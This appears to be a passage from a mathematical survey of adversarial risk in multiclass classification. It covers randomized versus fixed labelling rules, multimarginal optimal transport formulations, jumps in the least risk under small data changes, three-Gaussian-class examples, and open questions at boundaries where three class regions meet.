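| ε | Balls | Least risk, fixed labels | Least risk, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | disjoint | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | overlap in pairs | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 or more | share a point | 2/3 | 2/3 |

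This example needs at least two dimensions, because three intervals on a line that overlap in pairs always share a point.

### Why two classes never need random labels

With two classes, the earlier cutoff argument for soft labels also covers random rules. A random rule has the same risk as a mixture of fixed rules, one for each cutoff, so at least one of those fixed rules does at least as well as the random rule. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) notes that this can fail with more than two classes.

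In the triangle, no such mixture of fixed rules exists. Such a mixture would have to protect each of the three points with probability 1/2, for a total of 3/2. But a fixed labelling protects at most one point, so the three probabilities add up to at most 1. The random rule avoids this limit only because it draws the label after the attacker has chosen a location. If the attacker could see the drawn labels first, the risk would again be at least 2/3.

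The two-class duality between rules and attacks also fails here when rules must assign fixed labels. The hardest data the attacker can create have a Bayes risk of 1/2, but the best such rule has an adversarial risk of 2/3. The two risks are equal if rules can assign labels at random.

### Transport between several classes

With two classes, the attacker pairs points of opposite classes, but with more it can move points from several classes to the same place. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) derives the minimum adversarial risk in terms of these groupings.

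Suppose the attacker has moved each P_i to P_i′. The classifier's best response is to choose, at each location, the class with the most mass. The share of the data it gets right is then the total mass of λ, the smallest measure that is at least as large as every P_i′. The attacker minimises this share by making the classes overlap as much as possible. García Trillos and colleagues call the attacker's task a generalised barycentre problem, since a barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions.

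They then split λ into groups. A group takes an equal mass m from each of k different classes, from points whose ε-balls share a location, and moves it all there. The classifier gets one of the k portions right and the other k − 1 wrong, which gives

least adversarial risk = largest total of (k − 1)m over all groupings,

where each piece of data belongs to one group. With two classes, every useful group is a pair, and the formula returns the paired mass from the earlier transport formula. In the triangle, three pairs with m = 1/6 give 1/2, and a single group of three with m = 1/3 gives 2/3.

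The attacker sometimes does better with pairs than with larger groups. Suppose three points a, b and c, from classes 1, 2 and 3, have balls that share a location. Three more points each conflict with only one of these: a class 2 point with a, a class 3 point with b, and a class 1 point with c. If all six points have mass 1/6, grouping a, b and c leaves the other three points unmatched and gives a risk of 1/3. Pairing each of a, b and c with the added point it conflicts with gives a risk of 1/2.

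A multimarginal transport problem couples several distributions instead of the usual two. García Trillos and colleagues combine all the groups into one such problem with K copies of the data. An artificial point fills the empty places in groups with fewer than K members.

In the classifier's side of the problem, each data point has a value q between 0 and 1, and the values add up to at most 1 in any group of points from different classes whose balls share a location. The largest possible average of q is 1 minus the least adversarial risk. These values define a rule in which the probability of label i at x is the highest q of any class i point within ε of x, and any leftover probability can go to any label.

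For a finite sample, this is a linear program on the extended conflict graph defined in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. Leaving out the edges that join three or more points makes the program smaller but gives only a lower bound on the optimal loss. When the three balls in the triangle share a point, using only the edges between pairs gives a loss of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

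García Trillos and colleagues warn that computing these values with general-purpose multimarginal solvers may take too much computation when there are more than four classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the dual approach to losses other than the 0-1 loss.

### Jumps under small changes of the data

The least risk can change abruptly when a data point moves slightly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) shows this with three equally likely points of different classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is measured in the ℓ1 norm, which adds the absolute changes in the two coordinates. With ε = 1, the ball around each point is a diamond, and the three diamonds share only the origin.

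The attacker can move all three classes to the origin, so the least risk is 2/3. Kim and Kwon's optimal rule gives each class probability 1/3 at the origin, and gives two classes probability 1/2 each where only their two balls meet. If the third point moves left by any distance, however small, its ball no longer touches either of the others. Only classes 1 and 2 then conflict, and the least risk drops to 1/3.

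Kim and Kwon prove that a small enough change in the data can lower the least risk sharply but cannot raise it sharply. The earlier example of two points whose balls just touch showed that such a jump can occur with only two classes.

They also conclude that the optimal rule itself must jump, claiming that every optimal rule gives class 3 probability 1/3 at the origin before the move and 0 after it. The claim is right after the move but wrong before it. The fixed rule that labels the whole first ball 1 and gives the rest of the other two balls their own labels has risk 2/3 before the move and 1/3 after it, so it is optimal both times. The choice of rule still matters, because keeping a probability of 1/3 for each class at the origin after the move gives a risk of 4/9.

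Kim and Kwon trace the instability to the hard limit on how far an attacker can move a point, and study attackers who instead face a penalty that grows smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)^p with p above 1. If each class has a density and occupies a connected region, the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes. Their proof that the optimal classifier is also unique covers only two classes and excludes a degenerate case. For any number of classes, they show that as the sample grows, a subsequence of the optimal classifiers for the samples converges to an optimal classifier for the underlying distribution.

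### Three Gaussian classes

Dobriban and colleagues derived optimal rules for three Gaussian classes, whatever the share of each class. In their opening example, the classes have means −μ, 0 and μ, standard deviation 1, and shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The Bayes classifier predicts the middle class in an interval around 0, but a rule that never predicts the middle class has lower adversarial risk.

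Taking μ = 2 shows when this happens. Suppose a rule gives the middle class the interval from −t to t. For each cut, the balance between the two neighbouring classes is the same as with two Gaussian classes, and the best position is

t = μ/2 + ln(0.30/0.35) / (μ − 2ε).

The alternative drops the middle class and cuts at 0.

| ε | Best t | Adversarial risk, middle class kept | Adversarial risk, middle class dropped |
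|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.205 | 0.316 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.274 | 0.325 |
| 0.354 | 0.88 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.398 | 0.347 |

The first rule assigns label 0 to a point at 0, and the attacker can push outer-class points into the middle interval from both sides. Dropping the interval misclassifies the middle class, which is 30% of the data, but leaves a single boundary where the outer classes are rare. At ε ≈ 0.354, dropping the interval becomes the better choice. The interval, 1.76 wide at that point, disappears abruptly, and the ordinary risk jumps from 0.206 to 0.316.

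Such jumps can also occur with two classes, as they did with the earlier straight-line densities. Dobriban and colleagues attribute them to the combination of robustness and a third class. This holds for Gaussian classes with equal spreads, because with only two such classes the single cut moves off to infinity without a jump.

They also summarise their results by saying that balanced classes face no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, but with three classes this can hold only for weak attacks. If each class in the example has a third of the data, the best cuts stay at −1 and 1 as long as the rule still predicts the middle class. At ε = 0.5, however, never predicting the middle class lowers the adversarial risk from 0.411 to 0.378.

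### Which two-class results carry over

In 2023, García Trillos and colleagues proved that an optimal random rule exists for any number of classes when the adversary can move each point within a closed ball. The rule's label probabilities are Borel functions. The proof approximates the hard bound on movement with smoother costs and shows that the optimal rules for those costs have a suitable limit. The theorem doesn't provide an optimal fixed rule when there are more than two classes.

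They also showed that open and closed balls give the same minimum risk for all but countably many values of ε. In the triangle, the exceptions are 0.5 and 0.577, the two values at which the risk jumps. Bungert and colleagues' existence proof for two classes and open balls is hard to extend to more classes, because adjusting each class's probability separately could make the total exceed 1.

With more than two classes, adversarial risk still splits into ordinary risk plus ε times a nonlocal perimeter, which now has one term for each class. For fixed labels, each term counts the correctly classified points of that class that the attacker can move into another class's region.

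The two-class condition of García Trillos and Murray for an optimal boundary also holds away from junctions. Suppose a stretch of boundary separates regions 1 and 2, and region 3 is more than 2ε away. Any class 3 point near the boundary is misclassified wherever the boundary lies, so only p_1 and p_2 affect the boundary's best position.

This argument fails where three regions meet. A rough calculation with fixed labels replaces the attack with a penalty on boundary length, so the boundary between regions i and j adds about ε(p_i + p_j) to the risk per unit length. All three densities are equal at a junction of the Bayes classifier, so the three boundaries have the same penalty per unit length, and the total penalty is smallest when they meet at 120°. The Bayes boundaries may meet at other angles. Bending them towards 120° involves the same trade-off as rounding a corner with two classes,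 so the change should extend over a distance of order √ε. This estimate ignores random labels, which might lower the risk further.

No theorem appears to settle what happens at such junctions. There also appear to be no known multiclass versions of Frank's test for uniqueness up to degeneracy, or of the largest and smallest optimal rules that Bungert and colleagues constructed. Those results use the fact that one class's region is the complement of the other's. Morris and colleagues also bound the distance from the Bayes region only for two classes, but they hope that their bound of order √ε, which allows corners, will help extend the theory to regions that meet at junctions.
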